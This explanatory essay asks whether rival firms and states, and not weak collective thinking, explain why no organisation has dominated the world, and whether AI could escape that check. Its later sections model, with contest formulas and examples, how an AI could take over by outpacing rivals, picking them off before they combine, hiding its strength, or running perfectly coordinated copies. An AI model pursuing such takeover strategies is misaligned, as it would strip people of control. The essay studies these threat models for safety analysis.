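# Rival firms and states as the reason no single organisation dominates, and whether AI could escape them

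## What is the argument about corporations, and how do rivals answer it?

Large organisations do mental work that no single person could do. A firm can design a passenger jet, and a state can run a tax system for hundreds of millions of people. Yet no firm or state has ever ruled the whole world. Many people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect a system far more intelligent than people, with goals of its own, to end up in control. Organisations seem to be a partial test of that expectation, because they outdo individuals at many tasks, they pursue goals that often clash with what everyone else wants, and people have lived alongside them for centuries.

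A *collective agent* is a group that pursues goals in a unified enough way that others can treat it as one actor. A firm or a state can count as one, and so could a set of cooperating AI copies. How much we can learn about AI from the history of human collective agents depends on why none of them took over. Perhaps each one faced others about as capable as itself, or perhaps organisations think and coordinate badly, and get worse at both as they grow.

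### What organisations do better than people

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, compares corporations with three kinds of superintelligence described in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Speed superintelligence thinks much faster than a person. Collective superintelligence combines many minds into a system far more capable than any of them. Quality superintelligence has thoughts that ordinary minds would not reach however long they worked. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity.

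The clearest contrast comes from Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page in an online reference work on AI safety that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky largely wrote. Boeing can surely design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had set out in 2010 to win at the board game Go, it would not have played much better than its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. Something similar happened in chess in 1999, when Garry Kasparov beat a crowd on the internet that voted on its moves.

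Different teams can work on an airliner's wings, engines and wiring, but a Go move can't be divided this way because its value depends on the whole board. More people can suggest moves, but the gain from each extra suggestion shrinks quickly. If the quality of suggestions follows a bell curve, each person's suggestion is independent, and the team always recognises the best one, then the best of ten suggestions will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, the best of a hundred about 2.5, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Going from ten people to a thousand therefore only roughly doubles the advantage. In practice the advantage is smaller, because colleagues share blind spots and committees do not always recognise a good idea.

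Experiments on small groups fit this picture. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a short survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a 1932 experiment by Shaw. Groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did, apparently in part because members caught one another's mistakes. In 1952 Taylor and Faust had people play a version of twenty questions. Groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. These experiments show little about a firm with a hundred thousand employees, but they suggest that the benefit of adding people depends heavily on the task.

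Arbital describes corporate strategy as more like Go than aircraft design, and corporations as usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. If that is right, it matters here because taking over the world would require a lot of strategy, as well as an enormous amount of divisible work such as making weapons and moving supplies.

### Grace's argument

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, used corporations to attack the standard argument for AI catastrophe ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Grace divides that argument into three steps. First, if people build superhuman AI systems, those systems will probably pursue goals, because systems that pursue goals are useful. Second, those goals will probably be terrible by human standards, because nobody knows how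 to specify good ones and install them reliably. Third, a set of such systems would probably take control of the future, either suddenly or by accumulating money and influence.

The same argument can be made with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals people would want it to have, and one that pursues only revenue may be useful for a while and then do a lot of damage. A corporation has far more intellectual capacity than a person, so power should gradually shift to corporations until humans control nothing. Grace admits that a couple of parts do not carry over (corporations do not come out of machine-learning training, for example) but does not think they are essential. Hardly anybody accepts the conclusion, however. People think corporations cause real problems but do not generally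 expect them to wipe out humanity.

If the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about corporations, then the argument "proves too much", as philosophers say, and something is missing from it. Grace does not infer that AI is harmless, and she ends the same essay by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. Perhaps corporations fail to destroy the world because the humans inside them rein them in, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. Grace asks anyone who makes the argument about AI to include that difference in it and to show that AI lacks the limitation in question.

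The demand still stands. AI Impacts included the same objection in its 2024 list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*.

### What the replies add

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who think AI catastrophe is likely without big advances in AI safety, answered Grace within months in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022). They argue that a corporation contains few people compared with humanity, so there is little reason to expect it to threaten everybody else. They add that a corporation might become dangerous if its members worked together extremely well, but its members only partly share its aims, and it has high *coordination costs*, meaning what a group loses to communication, conflicting interests, monitoring and mistrust among its members.

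Grace's version of the standard argument starts from systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and it is easy to doubt that such a system could beat a whole civilisation. Jenner and Treutlein instead expect developers to keep building stronger systems until one can overpower humanity. They think corporations have no comparable way of becoming more powerful than everyone else.

The point about size works much less well against states than against corporations. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, another reply to Grace, observes that the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. The Chinese state governs more than a billion people. Governments have also built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, so their record is much less comforting than that of corporations. Still, no single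 government has ever held power over everybody. The essay also suggests that corporations may look tame partly because governments restrain them. No government would let a large company maintain its own nuclear weapons, though some companies might well want them. The essay leaves open whether the record of governments helps or hurts the argument for AI risk.

The most relevant part of the Arbital reply here concerns an organisation's surroundings. Corporations operate among equally large corporations, larger alliances, governments, an opinionated public and trading partners they need. All of these consist of humans who think at the same speed and are just as clever. A corporation that outwits one opponent still has to deal with the rest.

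Arbital also notes that much of the pressure falls on managers personally. Suppose a company's executives had a rival's chief executive murdered. The company might profit, but the people who had risked prison would not collect all of the profit. In this example the outside world can restrain the company because its staff's interests differ from its own, so rivals and internal divisions are not always separate causes. The law would be much less able to restrain an organisation whose members did not care what happened to them.

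According to Arbital, a sufficiently advanced AI could differ on nearly all of these counts. It could think much faster than its opponents, improve its own algorithms, and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. These claims describe a hypothetical system, and Arbital offers no measurements for them, but they do meet Grace's demand by stating how AI is supposed to differ from corporations.

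### The parity explanation, premise by premise

A world is *unipolar* if it has one dominant actor and *multipolar* if it has several actors, none of which dominates. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) uses "singleton" for an extreme kind of unipolar order, in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. There is *rough parity* when no actor is so much more capable than the others that it could defeat any coalition likely to form against it. Rough parity does not require equality, so the fact that the United States is far stronger than Belgium does not by itself break it.

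A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take control of the world. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, what counts as one depends on the holder's situation. Technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since a country can have the weapons to ruin the world without having any way to govern it.

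The *parity explanation* is the claim that organisations fail to dominate because their opponents are comparably capable, and not because collective thinking is weak. As a reply to Grace, it comes to this:

1. Organisations surpass individual people at many mental tasks.
2. No organisation has gained lasting control of the world.
3. The cause is that each has faced opponents of comparable ability.
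4. An AI system, or several acting together, might face no comparable opponents.
5. So the record of corporations and states gives little reassurance about AI.

Critics dispute nearly every step of the argument. The mildest objection is to the claim that organisations surpass individuals. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* quotes the view that a superhuman intelligence has to match or beat humans at just about every skill, and that an organisation that beat even the median human at everything would be weird. This is a good reason not to call corporations superintelligences, but it does little to weaken the first premise, which is only that organisations surpass individuals at many tasks.

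The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012) that corporate entities already "own and control our world", and that humans face subjugation by them, though not extinction and not inevitably. His claim is about corporations as a class, so it doesn't contradict the premise that no single organisation has gained control. On single organisations, he tends to support the parity explanation, since he describes companies such as Exxon and Halliburton as negotiating with sovereign states as peers, weaker than a few of them and stronger than most. His argument still points to a limit of the premise, which is that a class of actors could hold most of the power even if no member of the class dominated the others.

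The most important dispute is over the causal claim that rival firms and states prevent any single organisation from dominating. The main competing view, the *internal-limits explanation*, is that organisations fail to dominate because their own coordination and reasoning stop improving as they grow. Both explanations predict that no organisation rules the world, so that fact cannot decide between them. Telling them apart would require cases in which one factor changed and the other did not, such as an organisation that lost its serious rivals and then either kept growing or stalled.

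Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) rejects the idea that things are heading towards a singleton, an AI without equals. It traces that idea partly to an assumption that an AI could modify its own processes and expand its own hardware to a degree unprecedented among humans. Grace instead doubts the idea because humans owe their power mostly to knowledge that they share and accumulate, and very little to individual brilliance. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years even with the help of John von Neumann, an extraordinarily clever mathematician. So an AI that outdoes a person will not necessarily outdo a society. Grace thinks the outcome probably depends on how much thinking the AI systems do in total. They probably could take over if together they were as capable as a million present-day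 civilisations, but probably not if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann.

The fourth premise is therefore plausible as worded, because it only says "might". The conclusion is correspondingly weak, since it removes one reason for comfort about AI but gives no independent evidence that AI will be dangerous. It could still hold even if corporations never took over because of internal weakness. Their record would then be reassuring about AI only if AI systems had the same weakness, and they would not if their copies cooperated as smoothly as Arbital imagines.

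### Two opposite conclusions

The parity explanation appeals to people who disagree about almost everything else. If powerful organisations have been kept in check by comparable opponents, then an AI that escaped such opponents would be dangerous in a way that no corporation has been. But the same premise also implies an obvious remedy, which is to ensure that there are many AI systems of similar strength to restrain one another.

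Bostrom describes how today's multipolar world can limit the damage when one state adopts a ruinous economic system. Competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people may leave, and more successful societies provide a model for reformers. None of these protections would operate under a bad singleton. Bostrom does not consider this decisive, because a world of many powers is prone to arms races and other problems that a good singleton could solve. He also thinks it more likely than not that a singleton of some kind will eventually form.

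In a discussion under *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one commenter thought it obvious that some corporations could threaten humanity's existence "if left unchecked". Another asked what the checks were, and whether they would be unavailable for AI. The first named monitoring, incentives and penalties, but pointed out that governments already struggle to tax multinational companies, which can afford teams of accountants to look for loopholes. An AI could apply far more intelligence to finding them. Someone who favours such checks will answer that other AI systems could do the monitoring.

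The hopeful conclusion, that rivalry among AI systems would keep any one of them from dominating, depends much more than the fearful one on the premise that rivals held organisations back. If that premise is true, keeping AI systems in competition would preserve that constraint. If organisations were mostly held back by their own clumsiness, evenly matched AI systems would still compete as organisations did, but without the main limit on their power. The remedy also requires the systems to remain rivals, which is hard to assume when they may be able to merge or may be copies of one another.

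## How do opponents of similar strength keep one another from dominating?

Suppose a battery maker finds a way to cut its costs by a third. For a while it earns more than its competitors, and if nothing stopped it, it could use the profits to lower prices and build factories until it dominated the industry. Usually, though, competitors copy its method and bid against it, weaker parties combine against it, or an authority over the whole industry steps in. The parity explanation relies on some mixture of these three responses, and each can fail independently.

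### Copying, combining and policing

When a leading firm develops a new battery, its rivals take it apart, read the patents and hire away engineers who know how to make it. They can do this without agreeing to work together or being hostile to the leader. The leader's costs also rise as it expands. To double its output, it needs more lithium and more chemists, and it has to outbid competitors who want the same ones. Chemists who see what their work is worth ask for higher pay, so part of the gain goes to staff and suppliers. States copy one another's weapons and compete for scientists in much the same way. But rivals must be able to afford to bid and to understand what they are copying, whereas a medieval workshop would learn almost nothing from taking a modern battery apart.

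Copying is also slow, and it gives no protection against a leader who is already strong enough to attack. Weaker parties can then pool their resources. Small firms can jointly pay for a lawsuit, and states can sign defence pacts. *Balancing* is when weaker actors arm themselves or form alliances to stop the strongest from dominating, and states have done both many times.

Policing works differently because it doesn't require the victims to be strong. A corner shop couldn't defend itself against a supermarket chain, but the police deter the chain from burning it down. The authority only has to be stronger than the offender, willing to act, and likely enough to detect the offence. If a price-fixing ring expects to gain $100 million and investigators have a one-in-ten chance of catching it, the fine must exceed $1 billion to make the scheme unprofitable on average. Courts and antitrust agencies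 can police firms, but no comparable authority can compel the strongest states, so states restrain one another almost entirely by copying and combining. A world authority that could discipline every state would itself be close to a singleton, which raises the question of what would restrain it.

### The contest success function

Economists use one piece of mathematics for many kinds of rivalry. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, list advertising, patent races, lawsuits and wars among its applications. A *contest success function* turns the strength of each side into its chance of winning. The most common version, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, credits to the economist Gordon Tullock, is

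pᵢ = sᵢᵐ / (s₁ᵐ + s₂ᵐ + … + sₙᵐ)

where pᵢ is the chance that side i wins, s₁ to sₙ are the strengths of all the sides, and m determines how strongly an edge in strength decides the outcome. When m is close to zero the contest is practically a lottery. As m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, however slight its edge. Hirshleifer points out that the equations Frederick Lanchester wrote for military combat in 1916 are this extreme case.

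If m = 2 and an actor is twice as strong as each of three rivals, its chance of beating any one of them is 2² / (2² + 1²), or 80%. If the three rivals pool their full strength, its chance falls to 2² / (2² + 3²), about 31%. If it can instead fight them one at a time without suffering any losses, its chance of beating all three is 0.8³, about 51%. An actor ten times as strong as each rival would beat even the pooled coalition about 92% of the time. The table repeats these calculations for a less decisive and a more decisive contest.

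| m | Double strength, against one rival | Double strength, against three pooled | Double strength, against three in turn | Ten times the strength, against three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 40% | 30% | 77% |
| 2 | 80% | 31% | 51% | 92% |
| 5 | 97% | 12% | 91% | 99.8% |

Whether rivals can stop a stronger actor from dominating therefore depends on how much stronger it is, on m, and on whether they combine. An actor as strong as the whole coalition has an even chance whatever m is. Raising m increases the advantage of whichever side is stronger, so it hurts an actor twice as strong as each of three pooled rivals and helps one ten times as strong as each. It also makes combining far more important. At m = 5, the actor with double strength will almost certainly beat its rivals if it meets them separately and almost certainly lose if it meets them together. At m = 1, it would do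 slightly better against the pool, because winning one hard fight is more likely than winning three easier ones.

The actor's chance of beating all three rivals in turn depends heavily on the assumption that it suffers no losses. If it loses a quarter of its remaining strength with each victory, that chance at m = 2 drops from 51% to about 31%, no better than if it faced them all at once. If it instead takes over the strength of each rival it defeats, as a conqueror might absorb a province or a company might buy a competitor, the chance rises to about 68%.

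These figures are illustrations, because nobody knows the right m for most real contests. Jia and colleagues explain that researchers can seldom observe effort directly, that morale and intelligence are hard to quantify, and that competing formulas often fit the same data about equally well.

### Ratios, differences and whether parity lasts

The choice of formula matters more than it might seem. In Tullock's version only the ratio of strengths counts, so a side with 20 units against 10 has the same chance as one with 200 against 100. Hirshleifer proposes an alternative in which the difference counts:

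p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(s₂ − s₁)))

Here k plays roughly the role of m. With k = 0.04, a value he uses in his own examples, a side with 20 units has a 60% chance of beating a side with 10, but a side with 200 has a 98% chance of beating a side with 100. If every actor became ten times stronger, rough parity would survive under the ratio formula but might well collapse under the difference formula.

Hirshleifer thinks the ratio version suits something like an open battlefield, with full information and weapons that stay effective, while the difference version suits conflicts where there are refuges, information is poor and victors tire. In the difference version, a side that doesn't fight still keeps a little, so giving up can be sensible and the weak may not resist. In one of his examples, the prize is worth four times as much to one side as to the other, and the side that values it less does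 best by not fighting and keeping about 7% of the prize.

Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, uses the difference version to study how power moves within a society over generations. Closely matched opponents keep accumulating power because each increment matters, and none of them pulls ahead. But an opponent who falls far behind has less reason to try to catch up, and the gap becomes permanent. Competition between matched opponents can preserve equality in small societies, but in large enough ones, if nothing checks the competition, equality becomes unstable and only concentrated oligarchies or strong dictatorships last. The model's contestants are families or interest groups inside a country, so the result does not carry over directly to firms or states, and an oligarchy still has several powerful members. But the model is a serious objection to the assumption that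 many competitors will automatically stay in balance.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model conflict between AI systems using the systems' lag in development and the time needed for attack and defence. They find that sole victory is less likely the more opponents there are at one time, since an attacker must divide its resources and defeat every one of them. This result is more encouraging than the previous one, but the two are compatible, because it can be hard to beat every opponent in one campaign and still possible to outgrow them over several generations.

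In Hirshleifer's model in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), a system with no ruler lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. Many actors can persist without helping one another if contests are indecisive, but the weaker ones depend on a coalition that may not form if contests are decisive.

### Why coalitions fail to form

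The worked example assumed that three rivals would pool everything, but whether they would want to depends partly on m. In a four-way contest at m = 2, each rival acting alone has about a 14% chance of winning. As equal partners in a coalition that wins 69% of the time, each can expect 23% of the prize. At m = 1, each can expect 20% either way, so they gain nothing by pooling. *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas, 1998) shows that, in a contest among three players, two will ally only if the contest has increasing returns of this kind. The two weaker players then tend to ally against the strongest, as the parity explanation requires.

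However, Skaperdas gives each player a fixed stock of strength, whereas real allies can hold back. They have a reason to, because the leader's defeat benefits all of them whether or not they helped. If one of the three rivals stays out of the fight, the leader's chance of winning rises from 31% to 50%. All three rivals bear that added risk, but only the one that stayed out saves its strength. If two stay out for this reason, the leader's chance rises to 80%. Letting others do the fighting is called *free riding*. Bloch (2010), a survey of formal models of alliances, covers Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser's classic 1966 account of it, in which small allies rely on large ones.

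Allies also know that they may have to fight each other over the winnings. In *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, Konishi and Pan (2021) cite an earlier finding by Esteban and Sákovics that three players competing for a prize they cannot divide will never form an alliance if one ally's effort is a perfect substitute for another's. Konishi and Pan find that alliances become possible when the efforts complement each other to a moderate degree, as when one ally has ships and another has soldiers. The earlier finding casts doubt on the alliance in the worked example, because adding the allies' strengths together treats them as perfect substitutes.

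People in laboratories cooperate more than these models predict. Ke, Konrad and Morath found in *Brothers in Arms* that there was much less free riding among allies than the theory implied, even though the allies had no contact and would not meet again. But this solidarity could disappear quickly once the common enemy was gone. In the experiments in *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent*, an attacker does best to pick the weakest target, so defenders who act separately waste resources trying not to be the weakest. Defenders who formed an alliance earned more and suffered fewer successful attacks, although the theory had predicted that they would suffer more.

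Coalitions are likely to lack the members who would contribute most. When Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) let players choose whether to join an alliance, those willing to put in the most effort preferred to stand alone. Their reluctance made sense, because when they were forced into alliances, they worked even harder and their partners slackened. Players who had chosen their alliance coped better with free riding than players who had been given no choice. Governments and boards of directors may behave differently, since they have far more at stake and can negotiate for years, but the experiments suggest that free riding is a serious but not fatal handicap.

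A leader can also buy off a member. In the example, neutralising one rival raises the leader's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, so the leader would pay up to 19% of the prize's value. The rival would give up an expected 23% but save what it would have spent on fighting, so a deal is possible if that spending would have exceeded about 4% of the prize's value. The rival should still hesitate, because it may later face the leader alone, with a one-in-five chance of winning.

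Unequal offers can weaken an alliance even if no member changes sides. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that allies were more likely to fight each other after a victory if peace would have meant unequal shares, and that expecting such a fight made them less effective against the common enemy. Letting them promise not to attack each other did not help, because nothing enforced the promises.

Finally, the rivals may misjudge the threat. A leader only 1.5 times as strong as each of them would beat the pooled coalition 20% of the time at m = 2. If they wait until it is four times as strong, it wins 64% of the time. Each delay seems to carry little risk, since the leader's growth might stop by itself, its intentions might be harmless, and a neighbour might act first. The leader also has an obvious reason to hide its strength while the coalition could still win. Rivals can also make the opposite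 mistake and exhaust themselves opposing a competitor that was never going to dominate.

### Equal ability and equal strength

The formula has one number for each side's strength, but two sides equal in ability may still differ in resources, speed or legal position. Hirshleifer notes that one could multiply each side's resources by a coefficient for how effectively it uses them. A side with no resources would then have no strength, however able it was.

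A genius with $1 million might get three times as much out of every dollar as a firm with $100 million, but her strength would still be only 3 against the firm's 100. At m = 2, her chance of winning a direct contest would be less than one in a thousand. She could look for investors, but they would want a share of the proceeds and a say in the decisions, so she would no longer be acting alone. She could instead grow her own funds. If they doubled every year while the firm's grew by 10%, she would match the firm's strength in about six years, provided nobody copied her in the meantime.

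Military history offers similar evidence. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios in Conventional Combat* (2018) reproduces the argument that in modern Europe even the most talented general would struggle against an enemy twice as strong. Napoleon won at Dresden with 120,000 men against 220,000, but he lost at Leipzig with 160,000 against 280,000, and Frederick the Great lost at Kolin with 30,000 against 50,000 Austrians. Such examples are easy to cherry-pick, but *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) analysed battles from 1600 to 1973 and also found that numbers were crucial throughout, though leadership, morale and surprise mattered too.

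A rich firm with ordinary staff is in the opposite position. It can hire the genius, or a thousand competent people, although extra people add much less to strategy than to work like aircraft design. But money and talent may not protect the firm from a court, which can stop it with a tiny fraction of its budget as long as the police and the banks obey the court and not the firm. The failure of such a firm to take over is therefore little evidence that its opponents were equally clever.

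Speed is a separate advantage. An actor that decides in a day what takes others a month can make about thirty moves for each of theirs. It might take on its rivals one at a time before they agree to combine, which in the example raises its chance of success from 31% to 51% without making it any stronger. An AI system could therefore escape parity because its opponents respond too slowly, even if it is no cleverer than they are. One that outthinks everyone could still lack the resources to dominate, like the penniless genius.

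## How nearly equal are human minds, and does their equality explain the parity?

Every firm and state employs human beings. If people are about equally able, that might explain why an organisation's opponents are seldom hopelessly outclassed. It would also suggest that an AI system could hopelessly outclass its opponents, since its abilities need not fall in the human range. Philosophers have drawn conclusions from human equality for centuries, but they have not all meant the same thing by it.

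### What Hobbes, Smith and Hart concluded from equality

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that people are so alike in body and mind that nobody can claim a benefit that others could not claim just as well. Some people are stronger, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining others in the same danger. He thought minds were even more equal than bodies, because practical judgement comes from experience, and everyone gains experience at the same rate. He excluded science from this comparison because he thought very few people have it. He added, half-jokingly, that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign of a fair distribution.

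Hobbes cared mainly about what people could do to one another. In *Philosophical Elements of a True Citizen*, an English version of his earlier book *De Cive*, he wrote that people are equals if they can do equal things to each other, and that killing is the greatest thing anyone can do. By that standard, a frail chemist and a champion boxer are equals, since either could kill the other. This kind of equality is close to rough parity, because it allows for big differences in talent and includes what the weak could achieve together.

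Hobbes thought this equality led to conflict. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so if two of them want the same field, they become enemies. Someone who plants the field must expect others to unite and take it. The safest course is to overpower the neighbours before they become dangerous, and the neighbours can reason the same way. Without a common power to keep everyone in awe, people live in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting. Kings have no such power over them, and Hobbes described them as standing in the "posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. He thought this did less harm than a war among individuals, because the kings' subjects could still get on with their work.

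Adam Smith (1776), in *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, thought that a philosopher and a street porter were probably very much alike until they were six or eight. Then they started doing different work, and he thought most of the difference in their adult talents came from that work. Smith concluded that human differences are useful because people can buy what other people's talents produce. Dogs cannot trade, so a mastiff gains nothing from a greyhound's speed. If he is right about where adult talent comes from, an organisation that trains its staff better will have abler staff, and its rivals can catch up by copying the training.

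The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, used equality to explain why people have laws. People differ in strength and even more in intellect, but nobody is so much more powerful than others that he could dominate them for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. This *approximate equality* gives everyone a reason to accept rules under which they leave one another alone. Hart stressed that people might not have been so equal. If a few were immensely stronger than the rest and needed much less sleep, they might gain a lot from aggression and little from compromise. (David Hume had made a similar point about creatures too weak to resist people.) An AI system that could run in many places at once and never needed to rest would be more like the exceptionally strong people Hart imagined than like actual people.

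Hart also thought that punishment depends on equality. Police and courts work because the people who support the law are normally stronger than any group that criminals are likely to form. If some individuals were far more powerful than the rest, trying to punish them could be as dangerous as their crimes. The weak would have to accept the protection of whichever strong man offered the best terms, and the strong men would sometimes fight each other.

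Hart's example of this situation was international politics. He pointed out that states have varied so enormously in strength that organised punishment of them has been impossible. His example still seems compatible with the parity explanation, because he was comparing states one by one, while rough parity also takes account of the coalitions they are likely to form. His world of strong men is itself multipolar. Equality between individual actors can therefore prevent domination, but so can a balance among unequal ones.

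### Measuring the human range

Whether people are nearly equal depends on the measurement. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives several examples. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and about four times as fast over a mile.

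These comparisons mostly leave out people who never entered the field, so the range across all of humanity must be wider. But they do not isolate intelligence. A researcher may be productive because of long hours, good equipment or helpful colleagues, and AI Impacts itself says it is unclear how much of the variation comes from general mental ability.

The numbers also measure different things. A runner who is twice as fast as another will win practically every race between them, so a ratio of two can mean total superiority. Ten ordinary researchers, however, might match one who is ten times as productive if the work can be divided. The Putnam scores give no meaningful ratio, because calculating one would mean dividing by zero. An easier exam would also have spread out the weaker students and bunched the best ones together at the top. For the parity explanation, the most useful measure would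 be how many ordinary people it takes to match the best person at a given task, which raw scores rarely show.

Chess has an unusually informative scale. The *Elo system* gives each player a rating based on results, and the difference between two ratings predicts how they will do against each other. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. If draws are ignored, the expected score is simply the chance of winning.

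| Rating difference | Stronger player's expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |
| 2,000 | 99.999% | 100,000 to 1 |

The chess rating formula is the difference version of the contest success function, with k equal to about 0.006. Equal differences in rating multiply the odds by equal amounts. Ratios of ratings mean nothing, because the zero point is arbitrary. A champion rated 2,800 has 3.5 times the rating of a beginner rated 800, but adding a thousand points to everyone's rating would lower the ratio to about 2.1 without changing the result of any game.

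The table also clarifies Hobbes's claim that the weak can kill the strong, since an assassin needs to succeed only once. Suppose ten people each make one attempt on a much abler target, with the same one-in-eleven chance as a player rated 400 points below an opponent. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 61%. If the gap is 2,000 points, that chance falls to about one in ten thousand, and the group would need roughly 69,000 attempts for an even chance. A small group can therefore make up for a moderate gap in ability, but the number of attempts needed rises very steeply as the gap widens.

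### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky has argued that the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on a long scale of intelligence, with mice and chimpanzees far below them. On this view, the two people seem like opposite extremes because we mostly compare humans with other humans. One argument for this view is that human brains differ very little from one another compared with how much they differ from the brains of other animals, let alone from other possible minds. People who accept it often expect AI to pass very quickly from below the dullest person to above the cleverest.

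Grace responds with the example of chess, where the best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart and the gap between random moves and amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. She takes the second estimate from guesses on a chess website, and it is too vague to settle much. The human range is five times as wide as that gap if the low figure is right, and narrower than the gap if the high figure is right. In either case, human players span more than a tiny part of the range from random moves to the best human play. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum post, similarly suggests that in cognitive tasks generally, the median practitioner is often much closer to a complete beginner than to the best in the world.

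Chess is a poor test of Yudkowsky's picture, though. A mouse can't play chess any better than a rock can, so the scale lumps together everything below a human who knows the rules, and the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee, which takes up much of his line, does not appear on it. But nobody has given his line units, and AI Impacts admits that no general measure works across all possible minds.

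The argument from similar brains also has a gap. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the inference that because human brains are similar, human abilities fall in a narrow band, and an AI would therefore become superhuman almost as soon as it was nearly human. One reason to doubt this is that small defects can cause large differences in performance. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people with the same basic brain design carry different collections of defects. You can usually make a machine worse by breaking a part at random, but this does not tell you how hard the machine was to design or how hard it would be to improve.

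*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, considers this theory as a way of reconciling Yudkowsky's argument with Grace's evidence. If the theory is correct, human performance can vary a lot even though human brains are nearly identical. But Grace's evidence would then be less informative about the future, because we would expect people to vary widely whether improving on the human design was easy or hard.

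If AI takes a long time to cross the range of human ability, organisations have longer to adapt while the systems are still roughly comparable to people. But an AI could eventually be dangerous however wide that range is, because the distance from a beginner to a champion doesn't show how much better than the champion an AI could become. AI Impacts explicitly leaves that question aside.

### From equal people to comparable organisations

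The near equality of human minds carries over to organisations because organisations all recruit from the same pool of people. A firm can hire the best strategist, but its competitor can hire the second best, who is likely to be nearly as good. All of these people think at about the same speed, so no firm's board can think much faster than a competitor's. Organisations must therefore differ mainly in how many people they have, how much capital they own and what methods they use.

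Size gives an organisation little advantage in the quality of its best people. The bell-curve calculation for Go moves also applies to hiring. If firms hire at random, the ablest of a hundred thousand employees will on average be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, against 3.2 for the ablest of a thousand. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, a hundredfold increase in staff raises the best employee's score by about 17 points. Real firms don't hire at random, and the bell curve is unreliable far into its tails. Still, a small firm that recruits carefully can compete with a large one for a handful of brilliant people, though it cannot match the large firm's number of people at any other level.

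If a few researchers really are ten times as productive as the rest, as Shockley's figures suggest, a laboratory that hired most of them could be far ahead of its competitors. Such a lead is hard to keep, because competitors can hire the researchers away. The researchers also cannot work in two laboratories at once or train exact copies of themselves. An organisation that owned software with their abilities could run many copies of it, and competitors could not hire it away.

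The pool isn't perfectly uniform either. A country that teaches nearly everyone to read has an advantage over one that doesn't, even if children in both are born with the same abilities. This fits Smith's account well. Some of what looks like a difference in ability between organisations will be the effect of their different methods and capital on their people.

### Equal minds and unequal power

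Equal minds are not enough to produce equal power, since groups of equally able people clearly differ in power. An average person in twenty-first-century America can draw on the accumulated knowledge of earlier generations, on banks and instant messaging, and on factories that embody their builders' ideas. Grace's Stone Age genius is an individual, but the point also applies to groups. A Stone Age tribe as clever as a modern town would still have had no chance against it in a war.

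Hart gives the harsher example of slave-owning societies, where enslaved people were as human as their masters but approximate equality did not protect them. He argued that a dominant group can hold even a larger group in permanent inferiority if it has better means of coercion, more solidarity and more discipline, and if the other group is helpless or unable to organise. The law's mutual protections need not cover everyone who lives under it. Equal minds seem to prevent one individual from ruling alone much more reliably than they prevent one group from ruling another.

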